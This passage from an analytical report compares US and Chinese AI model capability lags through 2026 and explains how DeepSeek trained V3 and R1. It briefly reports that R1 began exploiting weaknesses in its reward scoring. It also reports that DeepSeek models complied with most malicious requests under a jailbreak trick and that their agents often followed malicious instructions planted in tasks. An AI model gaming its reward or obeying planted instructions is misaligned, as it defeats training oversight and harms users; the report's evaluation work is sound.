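A commenter objected that attempts at the same task are not independent. The author then checked the results for individual tasks and conceded the point. Kimi K2 almost always failed the longest tasks, including some that the American models could solve. Repeated attempts help only on tasks that a model sometimes solves. A model that scores 30% because it always solves the easiest 30% of tasks and never solves the others will still score 30% after 45 attempts at each task.

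The user also needs a way to tell which attempt worked. That is easy for a program that can be checked with tests, and much harder for a legal opinion or a research plan. Low prices therefore shorten the lag for some uses and do nothing for others. To find out which uses benefit, a tester has to run the cheap model many times on the same dollar budget as the more expensive one, instead of calculating the result from a single success rate.

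### Why percentages mislead

Perhaps the best-known small figure for the gap comes from Stanford HAI's 2026 report, which found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed".

The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7% of 1,464. But Arena's Elo-like scale has no natural zero, and neither does CAISI's. If Arena had set every score 1,000 points lower, the same votes would still produce a 39-point gap, but it would be 8% of Dola-Seed's score.

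Under the usual Elo formula, a 39-point lead on Arena means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The top American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month, so a 39-point lead is roughly five months of progress. The gap has not closed, and its size is close to the lags that other methods give.

Another weakness of Arena is that voters judge which answer they like, which may have little to do with whether a model can complete a difficult task. Stanford HAI also cites Singh and colleagues, who argue that developers can test variants privately and train on Arena-style data, so a high rank may partly reflect preparation for Arena.

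Percentage differences in ECI scores can be badly misleading about the length of a lag. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, GPT-4, from March 2023, had 126 points and GPT-5.5 had 158, so GPT-4 was only 20% behind a model released three years later. When Kimi K3 came out, it scored about 3% below the best American model, which corresponded to a lag of 4.4 months.

Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% gap for June 2026 has a different basis. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* links it to LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks scored out of 100, but does not give the scores behind it. The October update is easier to check because 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. The difference of 2.3 points is about 3% of the higher score.

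LiveBench has a real zero, so this percentage is less arbitrary than Arena's, but it still depends on whether one counts successes or failures. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and Anthropic's fell 16.6 points short, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14% larger. Neither percentage measures the lag in time, which depends on when an American model first scored 81.1 on the same version of the test. The figures from Bloomberg Intelligence suggest that Chinese models have moved closer to American ones on LiveBench since May, but they don't show by how many months the lag has shrunk.

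### Models that developers have not released

A lag between release dates leaves out the weeks or months in which developers may use a finished model internally. How this affects the lag depends on how long each side waits:

lag between completion dates = lag between release dates + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the leader waits three months to release a finished model and the follower waits one, a six-month lag between releases means the follower is really eight months behind. If both wait equally long, the real lag is also six months.

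The evidence on how long the leader delays release comes from a few cases. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its limited launch on April 7. Anthropic did not sell a model of similar ability to the general public until Claude Fable 5 in June, three and a half months after employees first used Mythos Preview. OpenAI released o3 about four months after announcing it. scaling01 also suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add a month to the lag, but offers no data for this.

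A plausible range for the leader's delay is thus one to four months, but the evidence for it is weak. These cases drew attention partly because the delays were visible, so they may not be typical. It is also unclear whether the version Anthropic's employees used in February was the one the company launched in April.

Even less is known about how long followers hold models back. A Chinese developer might also delay a release to test the model, to wait for official approval or because it lacks the chips to serve many users. Open-weight developers can have a second delay, between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights. Moonshot planned a gap of 11 days for Kimi K3. Adding the American delay to a published lag without subtracting any Chinese delay will make the lag too long.

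A powerful unreleased model widens the score gap immediately, but it changes the lag only if it passed the follower's level before any released model did. The first released American model clearly ahead of Kimi K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on March 5. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI, also well above Kimi K3. If we count Mythos Preview from its first day of internal use, February 24, the Americans passed Kimi K3's level nine days earlier, and Kimi K3's lag at launch rises from 4.4 months to 4.7. The true figure could be higher, because OpenAI may have finished GPT-5.4 Pro well before February 24.

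### A checklist for published lags

- Is the follower's model the best one from that country, or just the one that the tester happened to examine?
- Who chose the tests, and did they choose them before seeing the results?
- How large is the gap on held-out tests, and on tests where the leader scores below 90%?
- Did the tester use the developer's recommended settings and reproduce at least one of its published scores?
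- Did both models get the same budget, and was it in tokens or in dollars?
- If the gap is a percentage, what is it a percentage of, and when did the leader pass the follower's current score?
- Do the dates refer to completion, announcement, release or the publication of weights, and are they the same kind of date for both sides?

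## Chinese developers from Ernie Bot to Kimi K3

Chinese developers took about 15 months to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They have matched later record-setting American models in four to eight months. The table below applies Epoch AI's matching rule to the September 2026 edition of the ECI, which covers Chinese models from mid-2023 to the summer of 2026.

In each of the first 11 rows, the American model set a new record on the index. A Chinese model counts as a match if it scored within one point of that record. The fourth column applies a stricter standard by showing how long it took for a Chinese model to score higher. The table leaves out a few smaller American records. The last three rows use other measurements.

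| American model | First Chinese match | Lag in months | Months until a Chinese model scored higher | Source of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 14, 2023) | Qwen2-72B (June 7, 2024) | 14.8 | 18.2 | ECI |
| GPT-4o (May 13, 2024) | Qwen2.5-72B (September 19, 2024) | 4.2 | 4.2 | ECI |
| o1-mini (September 12, 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 20, 2025) | 4.3 | 4.3 | ECI |
| o1 (December 17, 2024) | DeepSeek-R1, updated (May 28, 2025) | 5.3 | 7.2 | ECI |
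| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 31, 2025) | Qwen3 Thinking (July 25, 2025) | 3.8 | 3.8 | ECI |
| o3 (April 16, 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 6, 2025) | 6.7 | 9.4 | ECI |
| GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | Qwen 3.6 Plus (March 31, 2026) | 7.8 | 8.0 | ECI |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 18, 2025) | Qwen3.7-Max (May 19, 2026) | 6.0 | 6.0 | ECI |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 11, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 16, 2026) | 7.1 | 7.1 | ECI |
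| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 5, 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 16, 2026) | 5.3 | 5.3 | ECI |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 5, 2026) | none by September 1, 2026 | over 5.9 | over 5.9 | ECI |
| GPT-5.2 (December 11, 2025) | GLM-5.2 (June 16, 2026) | 6.1 | – | CAISI's tests |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 16, 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 16, 2026) | 2.0 | – | **Developer's own scores** (Z.ai, coding only) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 28, 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 16, 2026) | 1.6 | – | **Developer's own scores** (Moonshot AI, 30 of 35 tests) |

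The index includes some developer-reported results, but only the last two rows rely entirely on such results. Those rows also show the shortest lags, for different reasons. Z.ai's claim covers only coding, and GLM-5.2 scores almost four points below Claude Opus 4.7 on the whole index. Moonshot's claim is much better supported, since Kimi K3 scores within half a point of Claude Opus 4.8 on the ECI. But another American model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had already scored higher than Opus 4.8 in March, so Kimi K3 could match a seven-week-old model and still be more than four months behind the frontier.

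Epoch AI originally estimated that a Chinese model first matched GPT-4 in May 2024, a lag of 14 months. In the September 2026 edition, DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, scores 1.6 points below GPT-4, so the first Chinese model to match it is Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released that June.

### From Ernie Bot to Qwen2

Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4. It showed recorded demonstrations instead of a live one, and its shares fell that day. Ernie Bot has no ECI score, so its lag behind GPT-4 on that index is unknown.

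The first Chinese models on the index were small and open-weight. Baichuan's first model scored 89.6 points in June 2023, when GPT-4 scored 126.2. Later that month, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, released ChatGLM2-6B, which scored 98.2. Researchers from Tsinghua University had founded the company in 2019, and it had been releasing GLM models since 2021.

Chinese models improved quickly over the rest of the year. In September, Alibaba's Qwen-14B matched the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model. In November, Yi-34B, from the start-up 01.AI, scored 117.0, which was nine points below GPT-4 but above the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, the leading American open-weight model of that summer. The index may understate what Chinese companies could do in 2023 because it has no scores for closed Chinese services such as Ernie Bot.

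American companies also struggled to match GPT-4. It led the index for roughly a year, while the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the first model from another American company to come within a point of GPT-4, in February 2024. China's Qwen2-72B did so just over three months later. Most of China's 15-month lag had therefore passed before any other American company came that close.

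### The wider field of 2025

DeepSeek held the Chinese record for the first half of 2025 with its R1 model, but other companies were close. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April, scored 139.6, almost the same as R1. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 followed in July with 140.6. Unlike R1, Kimi K2 answered without reasoning at length first. It scored three points higher than OpenAI's best model of that kind, GPT-4.5, which was then four and a half months old.

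Alibaba took the Chinese record later in July with a reasoning version of Qwen3, which scored 144.8, level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March. Z.ai was further behind. Its GLM-4.6, released at the end of September, scored 141.3, level with OpenAI's o3-mini, which was then eight months old. GLM-4.5, released that summer, has no ECI score.

In November, Kimi K2 Thinking came within a point of o3. CAISI tested it separately and also concluded that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1 from August. CAISI found it weaker than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 at cyber and software tasks that require many steps. In the month after its release, users downloaded it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, only a tenth as often as they had downloaded R1 in its first month.

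### The releases of 2026

In the spring of 2026, several Chinese companies reached GPT-5's level at almost the same time. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus came within a point of GPT-5 on March 31, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored higher than GPT-5 a week later. In Epoch AI's May 2026 edition, Qwen 3.6 Plus is also the first Chinese model to come within a point, but GLM-5.1 scores just below GPT-5. The first Chinese models to beat GPT-5 in that edition are Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, both released on April 20.

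GLM-5.2 came out on June 16. According to CAISI, it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and about level with GPT-5.2 overall. CAISI accepted Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model for coding, but not its claim that the model ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

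On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 153.3, a gap just outside the one-point tolerance for a match. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released four weeks before GLM-5.2, was the first Chinese model to match GPT-5.2 on that index. The lag is 5.2 months by the ECI, close to the 6.1 months by CAISI's tests.

Kimi K3, released on July 16, had a much bigger impact. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. Fortune treated Kimi K3 as that model, but Moonshot itself said, as Import AI noted, that Kimi K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

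Independent measurements are consistent with Moonshot's account. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third on its index with a score of 57, behind those two models. It also counted six developers at the frontier, up from two in early June, but it included every company with a model scoring at least 51, however far ahead the best models were. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored exactly 51, so a slightly higher cut-off would have excluded the company.

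It is also unclear whether Kimi K3 broke from the earlier pace of Chinese progress. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 from a mix of Epoch AI's and Moonshot's results, and thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that this was exactly on the Chinese trend line. The September edition raised the score to 157.3, somewhat above the line. But the 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so the model may have been no better than the trend predicted.

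Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max followed on August 2. It scored 156.4, slightly above GPT-5.3 Codex from February, but did not beat Kimi K3.

Much less is known about GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on November 23. It uses a "loop transformer", which runs the same group of layers several times to make the network deeper without adding parameters. 송 (2026), in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐*, reported Z.ai's claim that the model has 750 billion parameters but performs like one with two to three trillion. The published figures supporting this claim came from a test model with only 30 billion parameters.

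Outsiders have had limited opportunity to test GLM-5.4. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported that Z.ai was offering the model through its coding subscription. According to Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026), the company says it will publish the weights after more safety work. Willison tried his usual informal test, a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, and found the result about as good as GLM-5.3's. This is not enough evidence to tell which American model GLM-5.4 is comparable to.

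### How the Chinese lead rotates

Between July 2025 and July 2026, Chinese developers set ten national records on the ECI, each by a different company than the previous one. Moonshot set four, Alibaba three, DeepSeek two and Z.ai one. The record holder changed less often in the United States, where OpenAI set six of the eight records in that period and Google and Anthropic set one each.

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers and argues that the country doesn't depend on any one of them. For example, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, having trained it entirely on Chinese chips. "Dozens" is an exaggeration if it refers to the leading companies, because the same four have set every Chinese record since May 2024. But Gul's broader point holds even if we remove every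 Moonshot model from the index. DeepSeek then matches o3 25 days later than Moonshot did, and GPT-5.2 Pro 15 days later. China's lag on September 1, 2026 stays at 5.9 months, because Qwen 3.8 Max also matched GPT-5.3 Codex.

The companies have also tended to reach a given level at about the same time. Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all came within a point of GPT-5, or passed it, between March 31 and April 24, 2026. The national best-so-far line therefore reflects what several companies can do, rather than a single exceptional one.

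Because different Chinese developers lead at different times, the national lag is shorter than that of a typical company. On July 15, 2026, the day before Kimi K3's release, Alibaba was 7.1 months behind the American frontier, Moonshot and Z.ai were 7.9 months behind, and DeepSeek was 9.2 months behind. Alibaba was the closest, so China's national lag was also 7.1 months. An analyst who follows only DeepSeek, the best-known company, will usually overestimate China's lag.

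Using the best score among several companies can also slightly overstate a country's capability. Every score has some error, and the highest of several close scores is more likely to be one that came out too high. This also happens with the American scores, so the two errors partly cancel out when we calculate the lag.

### The position in December 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, the highest so far. The best Chinese score up to September 1 was Kimi K3's 157.3. The difference is about 17 points, but it compares a November model with a July model, using scores from different editions. The current score gap is probably smaller.

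China was at most nine months behind on December 5. The first American model clearly better than Kimi K3 came out on March 5, so the lag was nine months if no Chinese model has improved on Kimi K3. It could be shorter, because newer Chinese models such as GLM-5.3, Qwen 4 Max and GLM-5.4 may be better. For the lag to be six months, one of them would need to score about 161 points, three and a half more than Kimi K3. The Chinese record rose by 15.4 points in the year up to Kimi K3's release. At that pace, a Chinese company would have reached 161 points by early October.

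There is some evidence that at least one Chinese developer is only a few months behind on legal work. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of such work, Qwen 4 Max scored 23.7%, slightly above Claude Fable 5.1 (23.1%) and GPT-6 Astra (22.9%). Those two models led Artificial Analysis's index in September, according to results reposted by The Code. Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, scored 30.3% on the legal test, so Qwen 4 Max's lag on it is two to three months. But this is one test in one profession, and Fable 5.2 is much further ahead, at 32.9%.

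A lag of around six months is therefore a reasonable guess for December 2026, though it could be anywhere from three to nine months. An ECI score for Qwen 4 Max or GLM-5.4 would narrow that range considerably.

### Has the lag shrunk since 2023?

Many people believe that China's lag shrank after DeepSeek emerged, but the change seems to have been smaller than Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University suggested. He told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and only two to three months behind afterwards. Alibaba had already matched GPT-4 in 15 months and GPT-4o in four before DeepSeek released V3 or R1. Since R1, the lag has usually been longer than three months.

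The lag is certainly shorter than it was for GPT-4, but all of that improvement had happened by early 2025, and the lag has grown since. Applying Epoch AI's day-by-day rule to the scores it published in September 2026 gives an average lag of 4.1 months in 2025 and 6.0 months between January 1 and September 1, 2026. Without the one-point tolerance, the averages are 4.9 and 6.3 months. The score gap also grew, from 2.7 points when Alibaba set the Chinese record in July 2025 to 5.2 points when Moonshot set it a year later.

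The rule is less reliable for 2024. On September 19, Qwen2.5-72B came within a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI's first reasoning models had overtaken only a week earlier. Under the rule, China's lag was therefore one week, even though its best model was 7.6 points behind the leader. Without the tolerance, the lag that day was three months. The average lag from June to December 2024 is 3.4 months with the tolerance and 10.5 months without it, so neither figure is much use as a starting point for a trend.

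Another view is that the lag has fluctuated around seven months, growing whenever American developers introduce a new kind of model and shrinking as Chinese developers learn to build it. Epoch AI's published average for 2023 to 2025 is seven months, but much of that is due to the long time Chinese developers took to match GPT-4. The average in the newer edition is four and a half months for the period from Qwen2-72B's release in June 2024 to September 1, 2026.

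Reasoning models are the best test of whether new kinds of model reopen the lag. They did reopen the score gap, which reached 13.6 points when OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. Chinese developers could still match older kinds of model quickly. In March 2025, only 25 days after the release of GPT-4.5, DeepSeek's updated V3 came within a point of it. Both models answered without reasoning first. This fits the idea that followers take longest to copy new methods.

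But the gap reopened only briefly. R1 cut the score gap to three points within five weeks of o1's release, and Chinese companies matched o1-mini in 4.3 months and o1 in 5.3 months. They took longer to match o3 and GPT-5, which were improved reasoning models rather than a new kind of model. There is therefore little evidence of a regular cycle in which each new kind of model lengthens the lag.

The scores show more clearly that the lag was very long for GPT-4, shorter in late 2024 and early 2025, and somewhat longer since. The recent increase may not last. It depends on about half a dozen matches, several of them to the same Chinese models, and the scores are uncertain by about two points either way. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, two points equal almost two months of progress, about as much as the whole increase in the lag from 2025 to 2026.

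## The DeepSeek releases of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released o1-preview, one of its first two reasoning models, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that outscored o1-preview, 130 days later, on January 20, 2025. R1 became the best-known example of a Chinese company matching an American advance. DeepSeek's papers and later tests suggest that the company's training was perhaps two or three times as efficient as the existing trend predicted, and that China's lag was generally no shorter after R1 than it had been in late 2024. These findings are more modest than the conclusions many people drew at the time, which were that China had suddenly caught up or that frontier models had become cheap to build.

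### How V3 saved computing power

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, worked out the basic design of its models in V2, released in May 2024. V2 ranked fifth of 54 models at the time, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V2 (MoE-236B, May 2024)*. V3 followed on December 26 with almost three times as many parameters. V3 wasn't a reasoning model, but DeepSeek built R1 on top of it, so most of the computing power behind R1 went into V3.

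The largest saving came from a *mixture of experts*. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture of experts splits much of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A component called the router scores how well each expert suits the token, picks the best few and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. V3's router picks eight of 256 experts, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on combining DeepSeek's models. One further expert processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

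*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B took 2,448 billion, though it has fewer parameters in total.

The router in this design may keep choosing the same few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a small adjustment to each expert's score. That adjustment affected only whether the router picked the expert. After every training step, the software lowered the adjustment for overused experts and raised it for underused ones.

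V3 also uses *compressed attention*. While a model generates text, it stores information about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. V3 compresses this information into a much shorter list of numbers, which takes up 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs 7 gigabytes and Llama needs 52. This mostly makes the model cheaper to run, but it should also have helped with R1's training, which required generating millions of long answers.

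The third saving was *low-precision training*. Most developers stored numbers in 16 bits during training, while DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy calculations with 8-bit numbers. In theory, this doubles the speed of those calculations. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values, so a single very large number can ruin the precision of all the others that share its scale. DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups, regularly moved running totals into a more precise format, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company compared this method with 16-bit training on two smaller models, and the training error differed by less than 0.25%.

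DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China with slower connections between chips. The chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating, so DeepSeek wrote software that let them do both at once.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek published the chip-hours for V3 and converted them to dollars at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did the same for R1 in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, which also appeared in *Nature* in September 2025.

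| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training stages | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: producing example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: reinforcement learning | 41,000 | $82,000 |
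| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The V3 figure explicitly excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Since it is chip-hours multiplied by a rental price, it also leaves out the costs of salaries, data collection and running the finished service. It isn't what DeepSeek paid for its chips, either. If an H800 cost $30,000, 2,048 of them would cost about $61 million.

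In the final stages of V3's training, DeepSeek used answers from an internal model of the R1 series. The 5,000 hours in the table are probably too few to include that model's training. The R1 total leaves out the training of V3 and the preliminary experiments that DeepSeek ran with a smaller model on older A100 chips.

The number of hours is believable. Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Over the hours of the main run, that is roughly 340 trillion operations per second per chip, about a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit numbers and an ordinary rate for a large training run. The $5.6 million is therefore a reasonable estimate for one successful run. It can be compared with the cost of the final run of another company's model, but not with an American company's whole research budget.

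### How DeepSeek trained R1 to reason

*Reinforcement learning* means letting a model try something, scoring the result and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepSeek first applied it to the V3 base model without showing the model any human examples of reasoning. The result was R1-Zero. Each training step used 32 questions and worked as follows:

1. The model receives a question whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a numerical answer or a programming problem with test cases.
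2. It writes 16 attempts, each with some reasoning followed by an answer.
3. A program rewards an attempt if the answer is correct, and also if the reasoning and the answer are in the right format. It doesn't judge the reasoning itself.
4. The training software compares each attempt's reward with the average for all 16.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely, with a limit on how much the model can change at once.

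The comparison in the fourth step uses this formula:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 attempts are correct and each correct answer earns one point, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs questions that the model can solve some of the time, which requires a base model that is already fairly good.

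Using the group average also saves computing power, because the older standard method trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the reward for each attempt.

During training, R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try different approaches, although nobody had programmed it to do so. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English.

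R1 was the more usable version. Guo and colleagues began by training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. Next, they trained the base model on about 800,000 examples, 600,000 of them involving reasoning, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. For subjects such as writing, where no program can check the answer, they used other models to score helpfulness and safety. They used these scores only in the last 400 steps because the model had started to exploit weaknesses in the scoring.

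Much of the surprise came from the method's simplicity. DeepSeek graded mainly the final answers, while some researchers had expected rivals to need something much more complex, such as a way to grade every step of an argument or to search through many partial solutions. OpenAI had said it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but had not published the details or the model's full reasoning. Once OpenAI had shown that the general approach worked, there was less left to keep secret than people had thought. American companies later accused DeepSeek of training on their models' outputs, but the reward in R1-Zero's reinforcement learning came only from automatic checks.

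R1 was not entirely without warning, though. Alibaba had already released a smaller reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in late 2024.

### Whether R1 matched o1

Guo and colleagues describe R1 as on a par with o1 in mathematics, and their results support that. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME and o1 scored 79.2%. They give both models' scores on ten tests, and each model leads on five. But R1's largest lead is 2.5 points, on programming problems, while o1 leads by four points on graduate-level science, eight on code editing and 17 on short factual questions. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because DeepSeek had difficulty using o1 from mainland China and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports.

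The table below compares DeepSeek's models with American ones on two independent measures. The index scores come from the May 2026 edition of Epoch AI's ECI. The time horizons are METR's estimates for software tasks, at a 50% success rate.

| Model | Release date | ECI score | Time horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | 130.0 | 18 |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 136.0 | 22 |
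| o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | 136.7 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 22, 2024 | 134.4 | 29 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.8 | 39 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | December 26, 2024 | 133.1 | 18 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | January 20, 2025 | 139.9 | 27 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 147.3 | 92 |
| **DeepSeek-R1, updated** | May 28, 2025 | 142.2 | 31 |

On the ECI, the first R1 falls almost exactly halfway between o1-mini and o1. The updated R1 came within 0.6 points of o1, more than five months after o1's release. The December 2025 edition of Epoch AI's index gives the same order and a gap of 0.5 points. The first R1 had thus clearly beaten o1-preview 130 days after that model's release, but it hadn't matched o1. By the time the updated R1 roughly matched o1, o3 had been out for six weeks and was five points ahead.

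### Agent tasks, cost and security

METR tested six DeepSeek and Alibaba models in June 2025, running each one eight times on 131 tasks. It concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of working on their own as the frontier models of late 2024. The updated R1 had a time horizon of 31 minutes, which was close to that of the seven-month-old October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only a third of o3's.

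These estimates are rough. The 95% interval runs from 13 to 64 minutes for the updated R1 and from 18 to 82 minutes for o1. If the models have to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the updated R1 does slightly worse than the original, with both at about four minutes. METR also spent only about one working day per model getting the best performance out of it, less than it had spent on some earlier models, so it may have underestimated the Chinese models.

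CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, compared R1, its May update and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, the best American model did better than V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". But its results are gaps in scores and don't show how many months behind DeepSeek was. The American models included GPT-5, which OpenAI had released only two weeks before V3.1. At the end of September, DeepSeek's best score on the ECI was still the updated R1's. The first American model to beat that score by more than a point, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was six months old by then, which puts DeepSeek six months behind on this measure, not an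 unusually long lag.

CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less to use than V3.1 while performing about as well. Low training costs therefore hadn't given DeepSeek a clear advantage over every American competitor. DeepSeek's training figures could still be accurate, since a model that is cheap to train isn't necessarily the cheapest way to complete a task. Because the finding covers only one American model, it is weak evidence about American prices in general.

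DeepSeek's models did worse on security. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

### A break in the trend or a point on the curve

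On January 27, 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips if DeepSeek could train such a model for a few million dollars. But the $5.6 million figure was for V3, and DeepSeek had published it a month earlier.

The investors who sold were betting on a break in the trend in AI costs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was already falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, so a roughly comparable model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He thought V3 fit this trend,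 and that the new development was a Chinese company reaching that point first. Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, because his company competes with DeepSeek and his essay argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute can be used to check Amodei's argument. Epoch puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2.7 × 10^25 operations and V3 at 3.3 × 10^24, so V3 took about an eighth as much compute, while Amodei expected a third to a quarter. On these figures, V3 was two to three times as efficient as expected, or six to nine months early if the compute needed falls fourfold each year. However, the estimate for Claude is speculative, and a twofold error in it could remove most of the difference.

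The training compute needed for a given capability was also falling quickly before V3. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen2-72B matched GPT-4 in June 2024 with about one-seventh of the training compute. The two models came out 15 months apart, so the compute needed fell nearly fivefold a year.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) likewise concludes that V3 still follows earlier scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's size and training data to its performance. One piece of evidence is that DeepSeek trained it on about 22 tokens per parameter, close to the standard recommendation of 20. This is weak evidence because the recommendation comes from dense models, and V3 uses only a small share of its parameters at a time.

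The agent tasks offer better evidence for a break. In September 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had a time horizon of five minutes, about the same as GPT-4's from 18 months earlier. Three months later, V3 reached 18 minutes, matching a six-month-old Claude model. If both estimates are right, China's lag on these tasks shrank by a year in three months. But METR tested models from only two Chinese companies and had technical problems with Qwen2.5-72B, which might have done better with a larger token budget. The jump also came with V3, before the release that alarmed investors.

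The later record mostly supports Amodei. Before R1 was released, Alibaba had already matched GPT-4o in about four months. Since R1, Chinese companies have usually taken five to eight months to match an American record. If January 2025 had been a lasting break in the trend, the lags after it should have been shorter.

The number of people outside China trying Chinese models did rise abruptly. R1 was free to download, and *Assembly of Experts* attributes some of the attention R1 received to its being the first reasoning model to show users its full reasoning. According to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

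## Lags in reasoning, coding, agent work, cyber and multimodal tasks

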